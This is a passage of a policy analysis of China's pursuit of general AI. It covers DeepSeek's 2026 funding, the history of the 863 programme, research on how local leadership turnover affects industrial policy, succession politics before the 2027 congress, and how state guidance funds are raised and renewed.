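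Two funding rounds have since made that argument out of date, at least for DeepSeek. In June 2026 the company raised around 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, calls it the largest first-time raise by any Chinese start-up. Early reports of an October round, collected in Peng (2026), *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, ranged from $12 billion to $15 billion and named Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, as a backer. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* then put the total at nearly $16 billion, which exceeds ChinaTalk's earlier figure for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

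The two rounds total about $23 billion. The Bank of China's pledge averages $28 billion a year, but it covers the entire AI industry chain, and much of it is credit. DeepSeek, a single company whose founder says that only more intelligent models are of interest, raised almost as much in equity within five months. If it spends the money over three years, it will have nearly $8 billion a year for chips, electricity and staff. That is about a tenth of what Amazon invested in 2024, though Amazon's figure includes warehouses.

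Neither the decision to raise money nor the terms of the June round appear to have come from the state. Dina, citing reporting by The Information, attributes Liang's change of mind to the April 2026 preview of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could find and exploit software flaws. Liang concluded that matching such models would take far more data and computing power than DeepSeek could afford. Liang led the June round with around 20 billion yuan of personal money, although there had been speculation before it closed that the main state semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, would lead it.

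The structure of the deal protects Liang's control. Investors came in through a partnership that he controls, and a five-year lockup bars them from selling their shares until 2031, after the current five-year plan ends. They therefore cannot easily force a change of direction or threaten to leave if profits are slow. If the price and valuation are right, the whole round bought about an eighth of the company. Investors other than Liang supplied some 30 billion yuan, which would be worth 7.5% of the company.

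The state's most direct channel into such companies is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central state-backed fund that takes equity stakes in AI businesses. It reportedly put about 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's June round and received voting rights that other investors lacked, but neither the amount nor the voting rights have been confirmed. If the amount is correct, the fund received about 0.25% of the company for supplying 2% of the round, a twentieth of Liang's own contribution, so DeepSeek would have had little need of the money.

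The reported voting rights would matter much more than the cash. A tiny shareholder with a veto over, say, a foreign listing or a change of ownership could protect the state's interests without paying for DeepSeek's research, and the veto might not affect that research. A right to approve the company's strategy or its choice of chips would be more likely to affect it. The size of the stake doesn't show which kind of right the fund obtained.

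State investors were more prominent in October. According to The Information, the investors included "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions", alongside leading Chinese technology investors. Large state bodies were thus willing to pay a very high price for part of DeepSeek, a company with a declared AGI goal, though they did not necessarily share that goal. DeepSeek is also the best-known AI company in China, thousands of businesses use its models, and it is a plausible source of profit, so a state investor with no opinion on AGI would have had good reasons to buy.

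### Whether state money follows the companies or steers them

DeepSeek named AGI as its goal before it had any outside investors, including the state institutions that later put money in. It raised money because of an American model and gave its founder control of the terms. Zhipu is similar in that Tang Jie was talking about AGI and superintelligence by early 2025, and several state-led funds invested in the company that March, according to ChinaTalk. None of this required China's leaders to choose AGI as a national goal.

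State money can still change what a company does, even if no official tells it to abandon AGI. A developer that relies on bank credit has to find customers quickly, and under AI Plus many of the easiest to find are factories, hospitals and government offices. A company that accepts subsidised computing may have to use Chinese chips, which could slow its research while helping the state's semiconductor goals. The industry ministry's calls for bids rewarded commercial prospects. These pressures are reasonable, but they push companies towards useful products, and a company with less money than DeepSeek will find them harder to resist.

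Some companies are more exposed to these pressures than others. Alibaba can pay for much of its research from shopping and cloud computing. DeepSeek can draw on Liang's wealth, and its investors cannot sell for five years. Zhipu and MiniMax have public shareholders, who can sell whenever results disappoint. University laboratories and small start-ups depend most on grants and state equity, so the state may have the most influence over their AGI research, which involves the least money.

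Matt Sheehan's comments to Thompson suggest why the state has been content with this arrangement. Sheehan thinks AI is now "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most, a stronger claim than ChinaTalk's description of AI in early 2025 as one priority among many. But he thinks they value AI mainly for what it does for other industries and, unlike many Americans, don't see each new result as a step towards AGI. An investor with that outlook can buy a share of DeepSeek for its current models and treat its pursuit of AGI as a possible bonus that costs little extra.

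State investment is better evidence of a commitment to AGI when the company could not have raised the money elsewhere. DeepSeek could have closed its June round without the 1 billion yuan from the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Whether it could have closed the October round without state money depends on how much of the $16 billion came from state institutions, and on whether Tencent and other private investors would have made up the difference. A state-led round for a weaker company, with the money reserved for training and no early revenue targets, would be much better evidence that Beijing was paying for AGI itself.

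## How goals survive changes of leadership

DeepSeek's founder controls the company and its investors cannot sell until 2031, so its search for AGI could continue whoever governs China. A government programme depends on officials who retire, move or fall from favour. When they go, the programme often loses its name, its goal, or its budget and staff while keeping the others. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, could therefore stay in official documents long after the government stopped pursuing it, or disappear while state-funded research continued. Among earlier technology programmes, the 863 programme kept its name for thirty years while its goals changed several times. Much of the Made in China 2025 agenda continued after the programme lost its name, about three years in.

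### The 863 programme, 1986 to 2016

In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, urging the state to invest in strategic technologies. Zhi and Pearson, in *China's Hybrid Adaptive Bureaucracy*, trace the proposal to alarm at the American "Star Wars" missile-defence plan and at similar efforts in the Soviet Union, Japan and Europe. Deng wrote "Do not delay" on the proposal, and an expanded meeting of the Politburo approved the programme's founding document. The government launched the 863 Programme, named after the year and month of the letter, that November, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*.

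The founders tried to shield the work from the bureaucracy. They chose seven fields, including information technology, automation and biotechnology, and 15 themes within them. Committees of scientists decided which projects to fund, and the money went from the finance ministry through a State Council office to the chief scientists. This bypassed the ministries, which normally divided research money among their departments. The founding document was valid for 15 years, so the programme did not need new approval after the Party congresses of 1987, 1992 and 1997.

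The goal began to change much sooner, prompted by Deng himself rather than by a new leader. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, he called for high technology that would serve industry. Officials responded by adding projects to build prototypes of industrial products, which they ran themselves, with the scientists as consultants. From 1994 to 2000 these projects took more than half of the programme's budget.

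By 2001 the founding document had expired. Jiang Zemin, who had led the Party since 1989, had not given 863 the attention that Deng did. But the science ministry had grown with the programme and had a good deal to lose. In March 2001 it staged a huge exhibition of 863's achievements, which Jiang visited, and it then won approval to continue. The budget for 2001 to 2005 was 15 billion yuan, more than the programme had received in its first 15 years and over three times the earlier annual average, before adjusting for inflation. The exhibition may not have decided the matter, but the ministry argued for the programme when the top leader was paying it little attention.

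Hu Jintao, who took over in 2002, asked for "indigenous innovation", a phrase that nobody defined clearly. Wan Gang, an electric-vehicle specialist who became science minister in 2007, responded with 863's largest project, which divided 7.5 billion yuan for new-energy vehicles among 432 organisations. Officials took less than a month to approve a plan to show the cars at the 2008 Beijing Olympics, while other projects took more than 200 days to pass seven of the process's nine stages. By then, scientists had only an advisory role.

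The 863 programme ended in 2016, under Xi, after criticism of its effectiveness and of cronyism. The science ministry merged it with several others into a new National Key R&D Program. In PRC Ministry of Science and Technology's *Press Conference on the "Launch and Implementation of the National Key R&D Program"* (2016), a finance ministry official promises that the merger will not reduce government spending on science. Seven existing institutions under various ministries prepared to manage the projects, so many of the same people probably carried on. Xinhua (2016) credited 863 with the Tianhe-1 supercomputer, a crewed deep-sea submersible and a "super" hybrid rice.

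863's funding and organisations lasted through Deng, Jiang and Hu and into Xi's rule, but the founders' plan for scientists to close the gap with other countries in a few chosen fields had largely disappeared by 2001. An AGI programme could change in the same way, starting as basic research and, two leaders later, subsidising office software while keeping "general AI" in its title. The competitive funding in 863's original design did last. Other programmes copied it, and Zhi and Pearson think that merit-based selection became a partial norm in Chinese science policy as a result.

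### Made in China 2025

In 2015 the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade manufacturing in ten sectors, including chips, robots and electric vehicles. The plan was still in favour in February 2016, when a vice-minister of science, at a press conference on the end of the 863 research programme, listed it among the national strategies that had guided the choice of new research projects. In 2018 the US government cited it in its case for tariffs on Chinese goods, and Chinese officials largely stopped using the name. Premier Li Keqiang left it out of the government work report in March 2019, after including it in earlier years.

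The Made in China 2025 agenda is still easy to find. Chips and machine tools, both on the 2015 list, are in the opening section of the 2026 plan's chapter on science and technology. Electric vehicles had already been the 863 programme's largest project before they became one of the ten sectors. This continuity doesn't prove that Made in China 2025 continued under another name, since American chip controls would have made semiconductors a priority anyway. But officials who had built careers, factories and research groups around these sectors could continue that work when the slogan changed.

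Xi led the Party before and after the name disappeared, so the episode does not test whether goals survive a change of leader. It illustrates the risk of tracking a policy by its name. If "general AI" became a diplomatic liability, officials could drop the term within months and continue the research under another name. Beijing's city government has already removed the term from its main policy titles, while its AGI institute continues to operate.

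### What happens when local leaders change

China has had only three handovers between top leaders since 1986, too few for statistical analysis. City leaders change every few years, and economists have used their departures to measure how much policies depend on the officials who start them.

The largest study, *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025), uses 3.7 million documents to identify 115,679 policies that local governments carried out between 2004 and 2020. It follows each locally started policy as other places adopted it, and compares the years before and after its originator left office. Adoption slowed by 41.6% after the departure and did not recover. The drop was larger when the leader left without a promotion. For policies that a central minister had started, the number of adopters fell by 22.9% after the minister left. Luo and colleagues infer that officials promote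 their own policies to earn credit, and stop when they can no longer claim it.

These figures measure how policies spread to new places. A city that had already adopted a policy might keep it for years after its originator left, so the 41.6% does not mean that four in ten programmes end when a leader leaves. The smaller effect for ministers suggests that central policies depend less on one sponsor.

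*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether goals survive a change of leadership. The study used language models to read about 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and recorded which industries each city supported in each year. Its test of leadership turnover uses about 2.7 million observations, each for one industry in one city in one year. A city's support for an industry in one year predicts its support in the next, with a coefficient of 0.37. When the city's leadership changes, the coefficient falls modestly, by 0.05, or about a seventh. The 0.37 figure may understate how long support lasts, because the data appear to record when a city issues policies, and a city with a three-year plan may not need to issue another the following year.

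Fang and colleagues also found that cities follow their province's choice of industries more closely in the year of a handover, perhaps because new leaders want to show loyalty. Leaders who move between cities continue to favour some of the industries their old city favoured. Similarly, Jiaxuan Lu found that when a leader transfers between provinces, the economic topics in the two provinces' work reports become more alike, but the resemblance may fade soon after the leader leaves.

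Land allocation is a useful check on policy documents because a city cannot give the same plot to two industries. Shen, Wu and Wu (2022), in *City‐chief turnover and place‐based policy change*, examined where city governments supplied industrial land between 2007 and 2017. New city chiefs typically abandoned some of their predecessors' location policies at once and introduced their own about a year later. Chiefs with stronger hopes of promotion made larger changes, and the disruption hurt local development.

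*Time Consistency of Industrial Policy and Local Economic Performance* (2023) estimates the effect of such disruption on local GDP. It uses data on manufacturing firms from 2011 to 2016 to measure how closely a city's list of subsidized industries matches the previous year's. If the match is one percentage point closer, local GDP is 0.349% higher the following year. To separate cause from effect, the study uses serious accidents such as explosions and fires, after which local leaders can lose their jobs. The chance of a change of leader was 39% after an accident and 32% otherwise. But an accident can also harm the local economy directly, for instance if inspectors close factories, so the estimate may be too high.

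In the same study, city Party secretaries' terms averaged 4.88 years between 2009 and 2016, though more than a fifth of secretaries served only two or three. An ordinary policy in Luo and colleagues' data takes 5.38 years to reach half of the places that eventually adopt it. Many local leaders will therefore have left their posts before a programme they started has spread far, and basic research on AGI would probably take even longer.

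*Stimulated political decisions* (Hou and Li, 2022) argues that new leaders begin by supporting state-owned enterprises, which are politically safe, and adjust as they build local ties. Most of China's frontier AI developers are private, so a handover could delay their support by a year or two. DeepSeek could withstand the delay, but a small company that relied on city computing subsidies might not.

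*Temporary leaders and stable institutions*, a study of low-carbon experiments in Chinese cities, credits local "bureaucratic entrepreneurs" with helping projects survive the regular turnover of leaders. The comparison with AGI is fairly close because low-carbon policy also began without a strong local constituency. A capable official in a science bureau may do more to help a local AGI laboratory survive than the mayor who opened it.

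The evidence suggests that local turnover will push AI policy towards whatever the centre has stated most clearly. A new Party secretary looking for safe ways to show loyalty will find targets and dates in AI Plus, but for AGI only a promise to "explore" it. Anhui's subsidies for general AI are therefore more vulnerable to turnover than its factory applications, even though both have the same label.

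### What carries a goal over at the centre

China's central plans span changes of leadership. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) describes how a Central Committee resolution of July 2024 fed into the Party's proposal of October 2025 and then into the plan of March 2026. Leaders who take office in 2027 and 2028 will therefore inherit a plan that took almost two years to write and still has at least two years to run. The plan will continue by default, although they can change it.

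The documents change little from one plan to the next. The Party's proposals for the fourteenth and fifteenth plans both had 15 chapters and 60 sections, with similar headings. Harris notes that the consultations for the new plan produced few if any radical ideas. However, Xi was in charge of both plans, so their similarity reflects one leader's consistency as well as bureaucratic habit. This continuity protects the AGI line less than most, because the line apparently entered the text only after the Party's proposal. A new leadership could let it lapse without contradicting anything the Central Committee had published.

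The Central Science and Technology Commission could help a research goal outlast individual leaders. Its head is a politician who will eventually move on, but its office is the science ministry, whose specialists will mostly stay. The nearest evidence on how such bodies work is a summary of policy-document research in *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026). It reports that in areas the Party had placed under new Central Leading Groups, which are also high-level coordinating bodies, local experiments declined sharply and conformity to central policy surged.

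Local governments' conformity with central priorities would help an AGI goal survive a change of mayor or governor, but not a change of general secretary, because a commission that can make them follow one leader's priorities can also make them follow the next leader's. Ding Xuexiang is the commission's only known head, so nobody has yet seen how it works under anyone else.

The whole-nation system protects goals by giving many organisations a reason to defend them. Each of the 432 recipients of the 863 Program's vehicle funding stood to lose staff and equipment if the funding ended. This protection is poorly suited to AGI, because small grants like those of the 2017 megaproject cannot pay for a frontier model. One large national laboratory could build one, but it would be much easier for a new leader to close.

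AGI also lacks a national agency whose standing depends on it, as the science ministry's once depended on the 863 Program. The closest equivalent is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has a state key laboratory and students to protect. But it is a research institute and cannot bargain with ministries over the budget. The NDRC can, but it would lose little if the government dropped AGI as a goal, since AI Plus gives it a large role either way.

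### The October 2026 plenum and the 2027 congress

At its plenum of 26 to 29 October 2026, the Central Committee called the 2027 congress and adopted a resolution on Party discipline, according to China Daily's *Strengthening the Party* (2026). The Party is now choosing 2,360 delegates from 38 electoral units, with political loyalty as a main criterion. *“내 후계자는 없다” 시진핑, 20년 장기집권 길 열리나* (이, 2026) reports that the selection should finish by the end of June. Xi will be 74 when the congress opens. A fourth five-year term as Party leader would last until 2032, twenty years after he took the post.

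Xi has no apparent successor. *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), a report on the Cuban news site 14ymedio, quotes the China specialist Xulio Ríos, who expects Xi to stay on but is not certain. Three Asia Society researchers explain why Xi might delay choosing an heir. Naming one would give power to a subordinate whose decisions Xi could not fully control, but delay leaves nobody with the experience to take over. Ríos names Ding Xuexiang as someone to watch but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has picked him.

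Purges have meanwhile removed many senior people. The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 civilian and military leaders from the Party, and the Central Military Commission has shrunk from seven members in 2022 to two, one of them Xi. Of the Central Committee's roughly 200 full members, 35 have come under investigation or lost their seats in the legislature, according to a South China Morning Post count cited by 14ymedio.

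There is no sign that the purges have singled out the people who run AI policy, and the military has lost more of its top leaders than the science system has. But the purges could harm AI programmes indirectly, because officials who fear investigation have good reason to avoid expensive projects that may fail, such as AGI research. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution point out that Xi's own allies have been among the targets. A sponsor close to Xi therefore gives a programme less protection than it might once have.

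If Xi takes a fourth term, no change of top leader will test the AGI goal before 2032. Xi would be in office for the rest of the current five-year plan and oversee the drafting of the next one, for 2031 to 2035. The handovers of 2027 and 2028 would be among ministers, Politburo members and provincial leaders. The finding that minister-led policies lose about a fifth of their new adopters after the minister leaves is a better guide to these changes than the history of the 863 Program.

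### Steadiness under one leader, and its price

Xi's long rule may help China's technology goals last. Technology has been near the centre of his programme for years. *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy* (Liu, 2026) lists three personal interventions in 2026 alone: a trip to Shanghai to promote basic research, the national science conference and the World AI Conference. Officials and companies that expect the same leader until 2032 can plan on the same broad priorities, which helps with laboratories that take a decade to build. MacroPolo (2023) counts eight Politburo members with long experience in strategic technology sectors, the largest such group since Xi came to power. If they or people with similar backgrounds stay after 2027, the leadership's interest in advanced technology could outlast Xi.

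China's own history is the best argument against relying on one leader's long rule to keep policy goals stable. Mao Zedong led the country from 1949 until his death in 1976. His campaigns caused the longest interruptions to planning, and his rule did the most damage to science. Harris recounts that national planning stopped for a time after the Great Leap Forward of the late 1950s and resumed only fitfully during the Cultural Revolution. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin 2026) also describes the persecution of scientists and the closure of schools and universities between 1966 and 1976. Deng then made science and technology the driver of modernisation, and the leaders who followed have kept that broad priority for more than forty years, making it the most durable technology goal in modern China.

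Xi's China is far more stable than Mao's, and nobody expects the universities to close. A milder version of the problem remains, because when one person sets priorities, a mistake lasts as long as that person believes in it. Luo and colleagues found that central industrial policies fit local industry 18–22% less well than local policies did, and they mention central orders for wind farms in provinces with little wind. The economist Barry Naughton (2021), in a history of forty years of industrial policy, calls the present mobilisation behind new technology unprecedented and potentially risky. An AGI programme would be particularly vulnerable to such mistakes, since nobody knows which technical route will work and few officials would want to tell Xi that the chosen one had failed.

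A leader's long rule preserves only the priorities he holds. Xi's published speeches support AI that industry can use, and his firmest instructions warn against chasing distant or fashionable goals. Ten more years of those preferences would help AI Plus but might do little for AGI. His preferences could also change quickly. With Deng's approval, a letter from four scientists led to a national programme within eight months, and Xi faces even less organised opposition than Deng did. Xi's concentrated power would let him start a large AGI programme, but a successor with the same power could cancel it.

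Officials do not always carry out Xi's orders, either. In a speech that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in October 2026, Xi complained that officials fail to apply some directives or apply them wrongly, and that some proclaim loyalty while doing as they please. Part of this is resistance, but it also means that a programme with committed staff can outlast a leader's indifference, as 863 did under Jiang. The most informative appointments for AGI in 2027 and 2028 may therefore be the next science minister and, if Ding moves, the next head of the science commission. They will decide whether anyone in government has a job that depends on China keeping the goal.

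## How programmes survive changes in funding

The 863 programme ran on grants, so its supporters had to win a new budget when the old one ran out. Since the mid-2000s, central and local governments have also backed technology through guidance funds, which are state-sponsored investment funds that buy shares in companies and try to attract other investors. Unlike a grant, a fund can sell its shares at a profit and invest again, so a programme built on funds could in principle pay for its own renewal. The best-known renewal so far, in semiconductors, probably owed more to American pressure on China's chip supply than to profits.

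### One turn of the funding cycle

Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, used hundreds of Chinese documents to work out how these funds operate. A typical local fund goes through six steps:

1. A city or province sets a target and pays in 20–30% of it from its own budget.
2. It looks for other investors to supply the rest. Officials call this money "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned companies and state banks.
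3. The investors become limited partners, who put in money and share any profit or loss. A general partner, which may be a private firm or a state company, runs the fund and chooses the investments, though officials often have a say.
4. For several years the fund buys shares in companies, either directly or through smaller sub-funds with their own managers.
5. It then sells the shares, ideally after the companies have listed on a stock exchange, and divides the proceeds among the investors.
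6. The city decides whether to put its share into a new fund.

Suppose a city announces a fund of 100 million yuan that must return its investors' money in year seven. The city pays in 20 million and hopes other investors will supply the remaining 80 million, but they supply only 40 million. The fund's manager buys stakes in ten companies, two of which are AI laboratories.

| Stage | Million yuan |
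|---|---|
| Announced | 100 |
| Raised | 60 |
| Management fees over seven years | 10 |
| Invested, at 5 million per company | 50 |
| Year seven: four companies have failed | 0 |
| Year seven: cash from three stakes sold at cost | 15 |
| Year seven: cash from one company that listed | 25 |
| Year seven: paper value of the two AI laboratories | 20 |

The investors have their 60 million yuan back on paper, but only 40 million is cash. The manager can ask the investors for more time, but they may refuse. Selling the two laboratory stakes to another fund at half their paper value would bring the total to 50 million, a loss of 10 million. The manager might also use a buy-back clause, which is common in Chinese investment contracts and obliges a founder to repurchase the fund's shares with interest if the company has not listed by an agreed date. At 8% a year for five years, each founder would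 owe about 7.3 million yuan, and neither laboratory has made a profit yet.

The outcome depends heavily on the one company that listed. If the stock exchange had been accepting few new companies that year, the fund might have had only 15 million yuan in cash, and the city would have struggled to justify a second fund. The AI laboratories received 10 million of the 100 million yuan announced.

### Why funds raise less than they announce

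On average, real funds have done worse than this one at raising money. Using data from the research firm Zero2IPO, Luong and colleagues counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion. By the end of 2021, Zero2IPO's database had 1,849 funds. Only 480 of them had reached their target, and 633, about a third, had made at least one investment. Many of the others were still raising money, so not all of them had failed.

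More recent totals are harder to compare. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (杨, 2025) gives a combined target of 12.19 trillion yuan for 2023 and about 4.5 trillion under management in mid-2024. The rating agency Lianhe, in a commentary on the rules that followed the State Council's guidelines, puts subscribed capital, which includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid, at 6.44 trillion by 2024. These two totals are 37% and 53% of the 2023 target, so the gap has probably not closed.

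Part of the gap comes from the targets themselves, because a city can announce a large fund at no cost to show enthusiasm for a central priority, but must draw on its budget to pay for it. A fund manager quoted by Luong and colleagues had signed a contract to run a 10 billion yuan fund that came to nothing because the local government could not afford its share. How much a government can contribute depends heavily on its wealth. According to a private-equity executive in Beijing, some coastal governments can mobilise up to 70% of a fund's target, while some northern ones provide as little as 10% and leave the manager to find the rest.

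Private investors have had good reasons to avoid the funds, which favour long projects with uncertain returns. Many funds also required managers to invest half of the money locally. The best venture capital firms can raise money without accepting such terms, so the funds tend to attract weaker firms. In four provincial funds in Shandong, the government and provincial state-owned companies supplied more than 80% of the capital.

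A 2016 national audit found the same problem across 235 funds, but its best-known figure is ambiguous. In the CSET translation, "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", where "funds" could mean investment vehicles or money. If the auditors meant money, outside investors had supplied 15% of what the funds raised, compared with the usual target of 70–80%.

Many regions also set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies to support, according to a market research firm cited by Luong and colleagues. In 2016, Guiyang, the capital of the poor south-western province of Guizhou, opened a big-data fund meant to attract 100–150 billion yuan. The provincial leader behind the strategy left a year later, and by 2021 Zero2IPO had recorded no investments by the fund.

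Missing a fundraising target is weak evidence that a fund will not last, since half of an unrealistic target may still be a large sum. A fund is also harder to cancel than an annual grant, because the partners' signed agreement fixes its life for years ahead. Money the manager has not yet invested is less secure. In 2021 Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them.

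### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 China issued its first national guidelines for government investment funds. The General Office of the State Council (2025) told county governments to get approval from a higher level before starting a fund, and told every government to avoid running two funds in the same field. Local governments may no longer set up funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and may not force state-owned companies and banks to contribute. The General Office also encouraged them to drop requirements that funds invest locally, and allowed larger state shares and longer lives for venture capital funds.

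For AGI, the most useful part is the instruction to tolerate normal investment losses. Under it, supervisors should not judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year, and should excuse managers who did their work properly. A fund that backed a new theory of intelligence would probably need this protection, because it could easily go a decade without a sale.

Later rules give officials more reason to be careful. In January 2026, the NDRC decided that evaluation results would affect a fund's budget, the assessment of its managers and whether it continues (Zhu, 2026, *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds*). Under measures implementing the State Council's guidelines, each province must also list the fields its funds will invest in, following the national classification of industries. AGI research has no obvious place in such a classification, so a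 province wanting to support it would probably have to list it as software or robotics.

In June 2026 the State Council's office issued stricter rules, known to fund managers as Document 54, for all private investment funds. The State Council described some of the funds as tools of crime and hidden corruption. Counties and districts may not, in principle, set up new government funds, and provinces must merge existing ones. The State Council also made whoever starts or approves a government fund responsible for it, and told state-owned companies to prevent their funds from losing state assets. It also promised easier registration for funds that invest early, in small companies and for the long term. But officials who have been told both to tolerate losses and to prevent them will probably worry more about preventing losses, because investigators can punish officials for those but not for missed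 opportunities.

### The national venture capital fund

The NDRC and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund on 26 December 2025 to counter short-term thinking. According to Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, the central government is contributing 100 billion yuan and hopes that regional funds and their sub-funds will bring the total to 1 trillion. To reach that total, it would need nine yuan from others for each yuan it contributes, whereas an ordinary guidance fund seeks two to four.

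Two features should help the fund last. The finance ministry raised its 100 billion yuan by issuing ultra-long-term debt, The Edge Singapore reports, so the fund should not have to compete for that money in each annual budget. It also has a 20-year life, with ten years to invest and ten to sell, according to Zhitongcaijing (2025). The city of Xiamen, applying the State Council's guidelines, allows up to 12 years for sub-funds that back technology start-ups. The national fund is due to run until 2045, well after the current five-year plan and any fourth term for Xi.

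Fundraising for the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund has started below the announced level. The fund has three regional arms, covering Beijing and its neighbours, the Yangtze River Delta, and the area around Guangdong and Hong Kong. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) put each at more than 50 billion yuan, but company records in gmt8press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) show contributions of 29.6 billion, 47.1 billion and 45.05 billion. Together these come to about 122 billion, compared with the more than 150 billion announced. Other investors may join later, and 122 billion is still a large amount of venture capital.

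The fund's investment limits rule out frontier laboratories. It concentrates on companies worth less than 500 million yuan and invests no more than 50 million in each, according to Caixin Global (2025). DeepSeek's valuation in June 2026 was about 800 times the fund's valuation ceiling. A frontier company seeking central state equity would have to go to the National AI Industry Investment Fund instead.

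The national fund is better suited to a small company with an unusual approach to general intelligence, perhaps one based on brain science or robotics. gmt8press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) reports that at least 70% of the fund's money is for seed and early-stage companies. Even if every stake were the maximum size, 100 billion yuan would buy at least 2,000 of them. How many go to AGI research will depend on the sub-funds' managers, who have no instruction to favour it.

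### The semiconductor fund and its two renewals

The main precedent for a lasting state technology fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The central government started it in 2014 with a target of 120 billion yuan and raised 138.7 billion. A commentator quoted by Luong and colleagues lists its main shareholders as the finance ministry (26%), an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank (23%), the state tobacco company (14%), and a Beijing city investment company and China Mobile (7% each). No private investor took part. The fund beat its target because the central government could call on rich state-owned companies, which few cities can do.

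A second round followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan. In mid-2022 the Party's anti-corruption investigators opened cases against Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that managed its investments. The government still registered a third round in May 2024, instead of letting the first two sell their shares and expire. The third round was 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined. The six largest state-owned commercial banks, a new source of money for the fund, promised about a third of it.

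The fund's first round reportedly earned a return of 125% in five years, which may have encouraged the state to put in so much more. But a good return would also have been an argument for leaving chips to private investors, so it can't fully explain the increase. The nature of the industry is a better explanation.

Chip production is fairly easy to measure. Officials can check how many chips Chinese factories make, how small the circuits are and what share of each batch works. When the results fall short, they can see by how much and which machine or material is holding production back, so an official asking for more money can say what it would buy.

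The United States gave China the strongest reason to continue the fund. It restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from 2019 and imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, three months after the corruption cases became public. After that, slow progress at Chinese factories was a reason to spend more, because China could no longer count on buying the chips it failed to make. Without the controls, slow progress and the arrests might have ended the fund.

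Chipmakers also needed the money. A modern factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to earn anything, which is why manufacturing had received 67% of the first round's investments by 2019. Those companies, their workers and their host cities stood to lose a lot without a third round.

Progress towards AGI is much harder to measure than progress in chips. Laboratories can show that their models score better on tests, but no score marks the point at which a system becomes generally intelligent. A group working on brain-inspired AI may not even have comparable scores. The evaluation system promised in the five-year plan would probably favour large language models, since developers already have many tests for them.

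China's main foreign chokepoint in AI is still chips, and Beijing can respond by funding more chip factories, without an AGI programme. AGI would become a chokepoint too if American companies or the US government kept their strongest models from Chinese users and those models gave a large military or economic advantage. Liang Wenfeng's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos led DeepSeek to take outside money for the first time, which suggests that such a gap could change minds quickly.

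The companies closest to the frontier need state money less because they have raised large sums elsewhere. DeepSeek raised more in its two 2026 rounds than the Big Fund did in its entire first round. Smaller laboratories and university groups need state money far more, but they have little influence over the budget. AGI therefore has only some of the conditions that kept the Big Fund going, and a serious AGI fund that had a corruption scandal in its first decade would be much easier to close than the Big Fund.

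### When the state is nearly the only investor

State money now dominates the market where most Chinese technology companies look for investors. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data provider Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). "State-affiliated" covers national and local funds and state-owned companies, so no single office in Beijing controls all of this money.

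The rise in the state's share does not show how much more the state is spending. If state investors had committed 79 yuan in both years and private investors had cut their commitments from 21 yuan to 9, the state's share would have risen from 79% to about 90%. Chen describes the government expanding its role while foreign venture capital and private Chinese wealth retreat.

This has probably steadied technology funding. Private investors tend to leave in a downturn, when young companies have the least cash, and a laboratory that dismisses its researchers for two years may never get them back. State funds can keep investing, and under the 2025 guidelines they are meant to do so, acting as long-term capital that offsets the economic cycle. Foreign investors have adapted too. In November 2026, Yicai's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* described multinational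 venture firms moving from offshore dollar funds towards partnerships with funds backed by Chinese local governments.

The disadvantage is that guidance funds invest cautiously. Luong and colleagues report that in 2018 only about 6% of guidance fund investments went to companies at the seed stage and 19% to start-ups, while nearly three-quarters went to companies that were already expanding or mature. Officials have to protect state assets, and they gain little personally when a risky investment succeeds. Yue (2025) describes managers of state funds as under competing pressures to keep money safe, earn returns and benefit the local economy. Funding a theory of general intelligence that has no product achieves none of these aims in the short run.

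Caution also affects the terms of founders' funding. Luong and colleagues found funds using "debt disguised as equity", in which a fund appears to buy shares but expects the company to repay the money as if it were a loan. The head of a food company in Hangzhou said a competitor had applied to a local guidance fund and learned that the repayment period was only two years. A founder who must repay within a few years, perhaps from personal savings, will choose work that sells quickly. The January 2026 measures ban such disguised debt where it adds to local governments' hidden borrowing, but they do not necessarily ban ordinary buy-back clauses.

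Buy-back clauses protect public money from founders who exaggerate, and without them some officials would not invest in private companies at all. But a clause tied to a listing date treats an AGI laboratory that needs five more years the same as one that has failed.

Steady funding also depends on the state keeping its policy unchanged. Private investors disagree, so a company that one of them rejects can try another. But when more than nine-tenths of committed capital comes from state-affiliated investors, a single instruction from Beijing can redirect most of the funding. It could add or remove a great deal of money for AGI research within months.

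### Local budgets, losses and stock listings

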